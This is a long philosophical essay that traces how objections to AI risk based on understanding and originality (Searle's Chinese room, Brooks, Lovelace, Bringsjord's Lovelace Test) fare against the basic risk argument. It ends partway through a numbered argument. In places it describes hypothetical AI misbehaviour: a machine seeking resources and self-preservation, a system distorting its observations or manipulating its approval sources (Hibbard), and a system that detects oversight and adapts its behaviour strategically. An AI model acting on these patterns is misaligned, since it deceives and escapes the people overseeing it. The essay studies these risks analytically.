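# How objections to AI risk based on understanding and creativity have fared since large language models

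## What the objections claim and what would count against them

AI risk is the risk that AI systems more capable than people act against human interests on a catastrophic scale. Some philosophers and scientists have answered that the danger is not serious, because machines cannot understand anything or cannot originate ideas. The philosopher John Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from understanding. The logician Selmer Bringsjord and the physicist David Deutsch argued from originality. Their arguments differ a good deal in detail but share a form:

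1. A machine would need some ability X to be a grave threat.
2. Machines, or machines of the present kind, lack X.
3. So the threat is not serious.

Brooks's argument in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) fits it closely: a malevolent AI would need intentions and an understanding of people, and deep learning supplies neither. A month earlier Searle had reviewed *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in The New York Review of Books. For Searle the missing ability was consciousness, without which, in the passage that MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes, a machine has no real motives and so no malice. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the safety of advanced AI.)

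If a machine must have X to be a grave threat, and machines lack X, then machines are not a grave threat. This argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise, and different evidence bears on each. Tests of ability can show whether machines lack X. Whether a threat requires X depends on how harm comes about, and a machine that did harm without X would be evidence that it doesn't. Refuting either premise removes a reason for comfort but does not establish that AI is dangerous, which needs a separate argument.

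### The basic argument for AI risk

That argument combines capable systems, goals that differ from ours, and power to act. In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI reproduces, the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Designers give a system an objective, and since human values are very hard to specify, the objective will probably miss some of them. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can set will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. A capable system also has reason to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help with almost any task. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would still have a use for unlimited resources and for removing threats to itself.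 Such a system becomes dangerous once it can act on the world, through tools and infrastructure or through people who follow its outputs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that superhuman performance on cognitive tasks does not by itself establish existential danger, because much depends on how outputs reach the world and whether safeguards hold.

The argument doesn't explicitly mention consciousness or originality, but a critic can still hold that being "capable" requires one of them. The objections from understanding and creativity rest on this claim. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to a different part of the argument. He argues that being smart is different from wanting something, so a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. MIRI agrees that intelligence and final goals are independent, but replies that the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring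 resources, can be useful for very different final goals.

### A chess program and three verdicts

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Two years later, Searle described in The New York Review of Books how it worked. The program examined 200 million positions per second, tracing moves and replies twelve levels deep, and much deeper in some lines. A scoring function, which IBM said used about 8,000 factors, gave each final position a number. The program then worked backwards from those numbers to find the move with the best score.

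Searle argued that no computer understands chess merely by running a program that plays it. He imagined a man who does not know the game, shut in a room with a rule book. People pass in symbols that mean nothing to him, he looks up what to do, and he passes other symbols out. If the book is good enough, he wins games and the people outside take him for a strong player, yet he understands nothing of chess.

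Even if Searle was right that Deep Blue did not understand chess, Kasparov still lost to it. Someone who had reasoned in 1996 that a machine must understand chess to beat a champion, and that no machine understands chess, would have wrongly concluded that no machine could beat one. Searle did not dispute the result; he claimed that we could learn nothing about human psychology from it. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue controls and that may crush them. MIRI argues that this person has every reason to care about the outcomes the program brings about, rather than whether it technically counts as a chess player.

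An objection is *sidestepped* when the danger turns out not to depend on the missing ability, as in the chess case. It is *refuted* when machines turn out to have the ability, so a critic who had said that no machine could look twelve levels ahead would have been refuted. It is *left standing* when the evidence shows neither that machines have the ability nor that the danger doesn't depend on it. The magazine Distillations notes that Deep Blue could not adapt to a new strategy on the fly, so the match did not answer a critic who thought that a dangerous machine would have to adapt to the unfamiliar and that no machine could.

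Chess is a closed game in which both players see everything, and winning it harms nobody. The trading firm Knight Capital, which MIRI also cites, is a case closer to the worry. In 2012 defective code with no malice and no understanding of money made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. That loss is still far from a catastrophe for humanity, and a critic may fairly answer that the larger harm would need abilities that the smaller one did not. Evidence for "sidestepped" therefore comes in degrees, and moving from the recorded harm to the feared one still requires an inference.

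*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a completely unconscious system could pose risks if it can tell when people are overseeing it and strategically adapt its behaviour. Experimenters can test for that ability without a theory of consciousness. Bostrom had earlier taken a similar view of intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. He thought a machine could have it, but added that the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

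### Two senses of understanding

Functional understanding means having internal representations of a topic that support correct inference, prediction and action in new cases. Conscious understanding, which Searle says programs lack, means grasping meaning as a conscious being does.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an account of understanding that fits the functional sense. They take understanding to be a grasp of how the parts of a subject connect, not just a store of facts. This grasp lets one cope with novel circumstances and work out what would happen if things were otherwise. The philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical system "Blockhead" lacks it and mimics intelligence by looking up replies in a massive table. The table has no reply for a case that nobody entered, so experimenters can use new and counterfactual cases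 to test for functional understanding. No comparable test exists for conscious understanding. Searle conceded that he could not prove that a computer, or even his chair, is not conscious, but he thought neurobiology put the idea of a conscious computer out of the question.

The distinction matters because the objection can switch between the two senses of "understanding". A grave threat plausibly needs functional understanding, since a system that cannot predict how people and computers will respond can do little against them. The view that machines lack conscious understanding is also a serious philosophical position. But these two claims together don't show that machines pose no grave threat, because they concern different abilities. A critic who means conscious understanding throughout relies on the doubtful premise that danger requires it. If the critic means functional understanding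 throughout, the doubtful premise is that machines lack it, and experiments can settle a good part of that question.

### Novelty and conceptual leaps

"Originality" similarly has more than one meaning. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was highly effective, and a professional would almost never have chosen it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats it as a canonical example of novelty, a move outside the habits of human players that professionals later took up. The board, the rules and the meaning of winning were all fixed beforehand, so the move was a new answer in existing terms.

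A conceptual leap changes the terms in which people pose a problem. Deutsch gave an example to the podcaster Joseph Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Someone asked in 1900 what knowledge would yield as much electricity as anyone wanted by 2000 might have thought of better steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody would have looked for the answer in the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built to search only the avenues that seemed relevant in 1900 could never have invented nuclear power.

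Lin observes that machine search like AlphaGo's works best where explicit criteria can score each candidate, and worse where people contest the criteria. This might make leaps harder for such methods, since a new way of posing a problem may arrive before anyone knows how to score it. But a dangerous system may not need to make leaps. Finding an unknown flaw in software requires novelty, but it doesn't require a new way of posing the problem.

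### "No machine can" and "this kind of machine cannot"

Deutsch accepts that machines could originate ideas. In a 2012 essay posted by the Oxford Martin School, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a program that can think about anything a person can, must be possible. He based this on the universality of computation, the principle that a universal computer with the right program can emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do what a brain does. He told Walker that the knowledge of how to write that program is missing, and that he saw no sign of it yet. In his talk in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said both that AGI is inevitable and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

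Searle's claim covers more machines. He held that no computer understands by virtue of its program alone, but he allowed that artificial hardware of some other kind might produce consciousness if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues that AI fails in principle only if some essential aspect of cognition is non-computable. A wholly general objection would have to show this, and he says no argument for it has won general acceptance. He leaves open a possible exception for conscious experience.

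If an objection says that no machine can do something, a single machine of any design that does it refutes the objection. A narrower claim about one kind of machine is harder to refute but also less reassuring. When engineers change the design, the critic can say, perhaps correctly, that the new system is of a different kind, but then the old objection gives no reason to worry less about the new system.

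### How language models, reasoning models and agents work

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network whose developers train it to predict the next piece of text. They cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its numerical weights to reduce the average penalty

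L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next and N is the number of predictions. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. The formula fixes what counts as success and leaves the method open. A crude method would count how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a" in the training text. Beckmann and Queloz argue that models also develop far more sophisticated mechanisms, so the objective alone does not reveal how much a model understands.

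Developers then train the network further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human judgements of which answers are better. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lin stresses that both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so they produce a different model rather than add a detachable filter to the old one. The weights stay fixed after training. In use, the model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

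A reasoning model is an LLM trained further with reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with known results or programs that must pass tests. The model writes out many attempts, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely and those that led to wrong answers less likely. This matters for the objections from originality because prediction rewards a model for matching existing text, whereas this training rewards it for a right answer however it gets there. Similarly, AlphaGo trained on wins and losses in games against itself and reached parts of the game that human players had rarely explored.

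An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Software runs the commands in the model's output and adds the results to its next input, repeating this loop until the task ends. Every step is still next-token prediction, but the loop can change what the system achieves. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment. On that account, a modestly capable system in a critical role can matter more than a more capable one that only writes text, and neither capability nor agency requires consciousness.

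## 1980 to 2019: the claim that machines without understanding cannot threaten us

Searle's 2014 case against AI risk rests on his earlier argument about a different question, whether a computer could understand a story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of AI. On the weak view, computers are useful tools for studying the mind. On the strong view, a computer running the right program literally has a mind, and the program explains how human minds work. Searle had no objection to the weak view but wanted to show that the strong one is false.

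### The Chinese room

His main example was a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it represented the kind of thing people know about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the story.

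Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand, in a thought experiment that he later adapted to chess. Someone locks him in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch arrives with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back out in response to which shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch the script, the second the story and the third the questions, or that they call the rules the program and treat the symbols he passes out as his answers. In time the programmers write such good rules, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

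The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and his answers look just as good to them. He knows that the English story is about a restaurant, but he answers the Chinese questions only by matching shapes.

The man does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he understands no Chinese, so running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese. Restating the argument in Scientific American in 1990, Searle wrote that if the man doesn't understand Chinese solely by running the program, no other digital computer does either. He generalized the point using two terms from linguistics, syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) and semantics (what the symbols mean). A program consists only of syntax. The man has all of the syntax but doesn't know what the symbols mean, so syntax is not enough for semantics, however good the program.

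Searle anticipated the reply that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed that it does, and said that he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he thought that some things, such as his car and his adding machine, clearly understand nothing. In his view, we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open only because we extend our own purposes to our tools, and a computer running Schank's program, like the door, has no understanding at all.

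Searle assumes that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument puts no limit on what a machine can do. A program could converse, give advice or plan a campaign as well as any person, and Searle would still conclude that it doesn't understand. This helps the argument as philosophy of mind, because no advance in engineering can overturn it.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

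Searle presented the argument to several AI researchers and collected their answers. According to the systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and even leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy disputed this argument in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Dr. Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other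 conditions for understanding.

Searle had considered a version of this view, on which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thought his opponents' only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it gave the right outputs for its inputs, and whether that is enough was the point in dispute. He added that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand things, since it too processes information at some level of description.

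McCarthy's distinction weakens the memorisation answer, because what is true of the man need not be true of a process he carries out. But it doesn't show that the process understands anything. The two sides agree about everything the room does, so observing its behaviour could not settle which is right.

In the robot reply, which came from Yale, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera for eyes and motors for its limbs, so that it moves about, hammers nails and eats. Its symbols would then be connected to actual things, and perhaps these connections supply the missing meaning. Searle pointed out that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that cognition is more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know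 this and still only follows rules about the symbols' shapes. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only "as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

Searle treated a simulated brain in the same way. He imagined the man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The network produces the right answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the formal pattern of the neurons' firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states. He granted that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, we would find it irresistible to think it had a mind. We would withdraw that judgement only if we learned that it ran on a formal program.

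### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle applied this view to AI risk in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of *Superintelligence*. He added a distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative facts. As The Hedgehog Review (2014) explains it, mountains and molecules are observer-independent because they exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage are observer-relative, since they exist only because people take certain attitudes to them.

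Searle classed the computation that machines do as observer-relative. Woodruff's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* highlights his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4, but whose output means nothing until a person interprets it. Floridi objected to Searle's review in a letter to The New York Review of Books, and Searle's reply there extended the point to information. He said that a conscious mind contains information in its own right, while books, computers and temperature gauges contain it only in a derivative sense, because conscious people can read them.

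On this account, nothing inside a computer could want anything. Searle concluded that superintelligent computers, literally speaking, "have no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that there is no real danger of their rising up and killing us by themselves. The philosopher Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, reads the review as allowing one exception, that people may misuse computers as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Searle wrote that it is easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human they recognise.

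He also anticipated the obvious reply, that appropriate behaviour is all that matters. For many purposes, he agreed, it is. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody need care whether it is conscious. He made an exception for a malicious superintelligence. Written out, his argument is:

1. A superintelligence that destroyed us out of malice would need a real malicious motive.
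2. Only a conscious being can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer will destroy us out of malice.

Many philosophers would dispute the second and third steps, but even if all the premises are true, the conclusion rules out only one way a computer might destroy us. Searle needed to rule out every way it might do so without a person directing it. That requires a further premise, that only malice could lead a machine to kill people on its own, and he gave no argument for it.

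His own examples count against that premise. On his account, the robots programmed to kill have no motives and all the malice is in the programmer, but the robots can still find people and kill them. If the programmer means well but gives the machine an incomplete objective, as in Russell's argument, the machine works as before, with no more or less psychology. The only change is that nobody intended the result. Levine's comparison with fire raises the same difficulty, because a fire has no wishes but can still spread from the hearth of someone using it carefully and burn down the house.

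The claim that computation is observer-relative also fails to show that machines without understanding cannot threaten us. The claim concerns what makes it correct to describe certain electrical changes as adding or planning. The changes themselves exist independently of observers, just as molecules do. If they drive a motor, the motor turns whether or not anyone interprets them, as Searle accepted when he said that the robot moves because of its wiring and program.

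Searle could have argued instead that without consciousness a machine would never behave capably enough to be a grave threat. That would be a serious objection, which MIRI conceded nobody can rule out because nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve. But it would be an empirical conjecture about what machines can do. It fits badly with the Chinese room, in which a program with no understanding performs perfectly, and with Searle's remark that planes and cars need no conscious computer to control them.

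### Chalmers, Hibbard and MIRI on behaviour

One answer to Searle appeared before he wrote the review, in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers examined the argument that machine intelligence will lead to an "intelligence explosion". Its premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The main reason for the last two premises is that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself.

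Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would be an AI. Searle's objection applies to the last claim, since his water pipes emulate a brain but, he says, have no mind. Chalmers thought Searle was wrong, and that a system which duplicated the brain's internal computational structure would also duplicate its mental life. But he didn't want his argument to depend on Searle being wrong, so he defined "intelligence" only in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave, understood as the physical outputs a system produces. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs, he wrote, would "have a transformative impact on the rest of the world" whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

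This stipulation grants Searle's claims about the mind without changing the forecast. It doesn't show that such systems will exist, which the argument's premises are meant to establish, or that the transformation would be a disaster. Chalmers listed the end of disease and poverty among the possible effects, along with the end of the human race. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and said human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

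Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Searle's review within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). Searle had written that the inner processes matter in building an artificial brain, and that if they are wrong, the behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard replied that this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle had offered planes and cars as cases where consciousness doesn't matter. Hibbard pointed out that these machines are already dangerous, and that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe. He argued that computers that ran the entire world economy, or kept every human constant company, would be far more dangerous.

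Hibbard also described failures that involve no malice. A system that works to get good readings or approval may find ways to get them without doing what its designers wanted. It might distort its own observations, or it might alter the source of its approval, including people. He added that people competing with one another would use such systems as tools, and that the competition would make them careless about the dangers. None of this had happened by 2014, so his reply shows that the idea of danger without consciousness is coherent, but not how likely the danger is.

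In January 2015 MIRI published a single reply to Searle and Brooks that explained in more detail what the risk argument does need. It requires planning, which MIRI describes as producing possible sequences of actions and favouring those that rank higher in an order of preference. It also requires scientific induction, or devising and testing models that predict what will happen. Engineers have commercial reasons to build both, whether or not the result resembles a person. A system good enough at both might treat people as resources or competition because plans that did so ranked higher.

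MIRI compares a dangerous AI system to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them or having evolved to attack them in particular. It needs only good strategies for seizing limited resources. The argument can also be made without the words "goal" and "belief", by describing the outcomes the system tends to bring about. Stated this way, it doesn't rely on agency in Searle's sense, so his denial that computers have agency doesn't affect it.

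MIRI acknowledges that the reply assumes engineers could build something like Deep Blue that works on physical situations in general, not only on chess positions. Such a machine would have to learn the "rules" of unfamiliar environments for itself. Searle had said nothing to show that this is impossible.

Two other critics of the review accepted more of Searle's view of computers but still rejected his reassurance. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, and described them as "no cleverer than a toaster". But he argued that they outperform us at more and more tasks, because people have rebuilt the world to suit them, and that the pressing problem is what this lets them achieve. In The Hedgehog Review, Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, accepted that computers have no psychological reality. But people often behave as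 though computers had beliefs and desires, and he considered this more dangerous than any future artificial mind.

### Brooks on volition and timescales

Brooks, who founded the company that makes the Roomba robotic vacuum cleaner, reached Searle's conclusion for a different reason in a 2014 Robohub essay. He argued that the machines of 2014 lacked certain abilities that would take a very long time to build. He suspected that brains might not be computers, but went no further than "Maybe, but perhaps not," and he didn't argue that a program can never understand.

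The deep learning of the time could find a category in videos that matched cats. According to Brooks, it gave a machine no grasp of what a cat is, or of the fact that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It also gave the machine no goals, and didn't help it explain how it knew something, work out what followed from that belief, or judge what would be the case if the belief were false. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need all of these abilities and more. It would have to understand the world directly, have dexterous hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and know people well enough to outwit them.

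Brooks suggested that the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors pick up dirt rattling in the air flow, it circles the spot until the rattling dies down. Brooks called this a rudimentary understanding of dirt. But the robot understands people less well than a sheep does. It doesn't know that humans exist or that they have anything to do with the dirt, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

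Searle would have denied that the Roomba has any volition or understanding, because he thought a machine that runs a program has neither, however well it is engineered. Brooks used the same words for abilities that come in degrees, with a robot having a little and a dog having more. He meant functional understanding, so later machines could prove him wrong.

Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. His evidence came mostly from the history of engineering. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as birds do, and this took new mathematics of stalling flight as well as faster computers. Researchers had known for decades about the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting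 a machine's symbols with the things they stand for, but had made little progress on it. The Cyc project had spent twenty years writing out common-sense knowledge as millions of logical sentences, but it had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world.

The argument is weak where it infers from slow progress so far that human-level AI is centuries away. Brooks himself cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else. He concluded that nobody knows and everyone just guesses. MIRI quotes Sotala's comment that it was curious to write this and then state confidently in the next paragraph that such AI was too far off to worry about. If the forecasts are worthless, human-level AI might come soon or late. MIRI added that someone in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that aircraft were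 near, but had no grounds for saying that they were centuries away.

MIRI also denied that the worry depends on AI arriving soon, since the gap would still be a problem if AI were 200 years away and safe AI 250. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of machines that could do most human professions. Bostrom thought the respondents gave too little weight to later dates.

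MIRI's point about malice addresses only part of Brooks's list. A machine can be dangerous without ill will, so it doesn't need the "intent" that Brooks thought essential to being evil. But it plausibly does need functional understanding, which Brooks said was missing. He and MIRI disagreed about how hard that would be to engineer, and neither had direct evidence.

### Performance and competence

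*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) argued that people overrate AI because they watch a machine do one thing well and credit it with everything that a person who did that thing could do. Programs could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do this also knows how a baby's parts fit together, but the program might have learned only to detect features resembling an eye and a foot, with no way to relate their positions, so a collage of body parts could pass as a baby. The program was also useless for telling a robot where to reach to feed the child. Chess programs could beat any human but could not explain to a pupil why a type of move is good.

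Brooks gave a sharper test in 2017, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. If someone tells you that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you assume they could also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, whether you can eat it, and whether a three-month-old baby could play. Brooks wrote that the image-labelling programs of the day had "no chance" with such questions, because they could not answer questions at all and had no idea what a person was. He made the same complaint about games, where human players can adapt to a small change in the rules but Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not have.

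Brooks was right to warn against inferring competence from performance. A person who labels photos well also knows a great deal else, and a machine that does so may not. But this leaves open whether a given machine is competent. Brooks had separate grounds for doubting the competence of the image labellers, because he knew how they worked, but he had no such grounds for systems that nobody had built yet. He also acknowledged in 2015 that many researchers had once been wrongly sure that backpropagation, the learning method from which deep learning grew, had no future.

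A machine can also do great damage by performing a task without the wider competence a person would have, just as chess programs win without being able to teach chess. Brooks's point therefore matters to AI risk only if the dangerous tasks require broad competence. He had a fair case that they do, because outwitting people in the open world requires handling situations nobody specified in advance, and narrow systems fail in those situations.

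In 2014 Brooks had written about malevolent AI, which let MIRI reply that malice was beside the point. His 2017 essay also rejected the fear of an AI with values different from ours that might try to destroy us, which is closer to what Bostrom and Russell had in mind. Brooks argued that nobody knew how to build AGI or whether it could exist, and that people who could not describe its limits were treating it as magic. He also argued that it would not arrive suddenly. Less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before any evil superintelligence, and merely annoying ones before those, so people would have time to adapt. Bostrom expected a sudden advance once machines could do AI research themselves. This part of the dispute is about the speed of progress and does not depend on whether machines understand anything.

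### What each view led one to expect

Searle's view implied almost nothing about what later machines would do. His Chinese room argument of 1980 already assumed a program that conversed as well as a native speaker, and concluded that it understood nothing, so the success of such programs could not refute him. His review did suggest that whenever a computer did serious harm, a person would have programmed or misused it to that end. A machine that took a harmful course its designers neither programmed nor wanted would test that claim. Searle could still have said that the machine had no motive and so did nothing "intentionally", but he would then have been defending a use of the word, and the harm would have been the same.

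Brooks committed himself to much more. His essays suggested that in the mid-2040s the best AI would, with luck, have the intentionality of a lizard and probably not be aware of people in any serious way. He also expected machine learning to remain brittle, so that researchers would have to prepare special data and code for each new field. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event that had taken thirty years to achieve. He allowed that there might be others, but saw no law governing how often they would occur. A machine that answered his Frisbee questions within a few years would be strong evidence against this timetable.

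A good answer would count less clearly against Brooks's view of what such machines lack, because answering well is itself a performance. He could still ask whether the machine had the competence that people would infer from the answer. Testing this would mean asking the machine further questions that nobody had prepared it for, and seeing whether it could use what it knew to act.

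## 1843 to 2019: the claim that machines cannot originate ideas

A machine might use what it knows competently without ever having an idea of its own. Ada Lovelace made a claim of this kind in 1843, in her notes to her translation of a paper on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She still thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could handle.

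### Turing's reply

Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in a 1950 paper. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In the same paper, Turing replied to the complaint that machines never do anything really new. He said that perhaps people don't either, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also answered a weaker complaint, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. But a programmer can know every instruction in a program and still not know what it will print.

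Bringsjord and two colleagues called this reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* reproduces. They granted that computers do things nobody intended, but attributed this to rare hardware errors or to programmers who weren't clever or careful enough. They denied that the computer had originated anything in such cases.

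They have a point that surprising people doesn't require creativity, since a pair of dice can do it without having ideas. But the surprises they set aside matter for AI risk. In Russell's argument about incomplete objectives, the machine does what its designer ordered, as Lovelace said, but the designer didn't foresee the consequences.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), proposed a test of origination to replace Turing's. They complained that people who build programs for versions of the Turing test know they are only trying to fool the judges, and that the design of the test encourages this. Their own test concerns how much a machine's designer knows about its output. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, states it formally. An artificial system *a*,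 which *h* designed, passes if and only if:

1. *a* outputs *o*;
2. *a* produced *o* by processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
3. *h*, or someone with *h*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

Bringsjord illustrated the test to Mind Matters with a program that produces a sonnet during a conversation. If a programmer typed in the sonnet beforehand and the program prints it when a suitable context comes up, the program fails because its developers know exactly what happened. To pass, it would have to keep producing work that seemed highly creative while its developers had no idea how. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built Brutus, a program that wrote short stories. Even if readers admired its stories, Brutus would also fail as long as its builders could trace them to the rules and material they had supplied.

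Riedl reports the criticism that no machine can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could, given enough time, also explain its output. The criticism also applies to systems that learn, because someone could work out which data led to the output.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation. If following the computation step by step is enough, no program can pass, because somebody could always record the steps. If a person has to be able to grasp the explanation, a sufficiently complicated program might pass without being creative. Bringsjord told Mind Matters that the test needs updating for machine learning, where even the whole development team may not follow everything the system does. He would replace the developers with an ideal observer who fully understands everything that went into the system. A system could then no longer pass just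 because its developers didn't understand it, but Riedl's criticism becomes harder to answer, since such an observer could presumably explain anything the system did.

Bringsjord also remarked that neuroscientists have no idea how John Updike came up with a given page of *The Witches of Eastwick*. If they one day found out, the page would no longer count as original under the test, though nothing about the page or its author would have changed. The test therefore partly measures how much observers know.

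Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, drops the condition about the designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. The system passes if the evaluator accepts its output as a valid artefact of that type that meets every constraint. A referee who knows the field can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. In one of Riedl's examples, the system must write a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with a talking cat's help. Constraints like these make it hard to find a ready-made answer online. The output doesn't have to be beautiful or better than an unskilled person's work.

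The test also gives a score. Each evaluator begins with one constraint and adds another in every round until the system fails. If *nᵢ* is the round in which the system fails for evaluator *i*, and |*H*| is the number of evaluators, the score is

Σ *nᵢ* / |*H*|.

If three evaluators fail a system in rounds 4, 6 and 8, it scores 6. The test has no pass mark, so scores can only be used to compare systems. Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass the test in 2014, mostly because people had to describe the story's world to the program in advance.

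Lovelace 2.0 is much easier to run than the original test, but it is a weaker answer to Lovelace's objection. A system that passes has produced what an evaluator asked for, so a critic could still credit the evaluator with the idea. That becomes less plausible the more of the story the system fills in, and a request for a story with a talking cat leaves nearly everything undecided.

### Bringsjord on the Singularity

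Bringsjord also argued against the intelligence explosion that Chalmers had examined, which he and many others call the Singularity. Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), outlined one argument, and Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), published the full version, which Bello co-wrote. It concerns the belief that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. The authors compare this belief to belief in the miracles of Christianity, because both concern events that are momentous, unseen and distant in time. Fideism is the view that one should believe such things without evidence, or even against it. Their argument is roughly:

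1. Belief in such an event rests on argument, on perception or on faith.
2. No adequate argument supports belief in the Singularity.
3. Nobody has perceived it, and what people do perceive counts against it.
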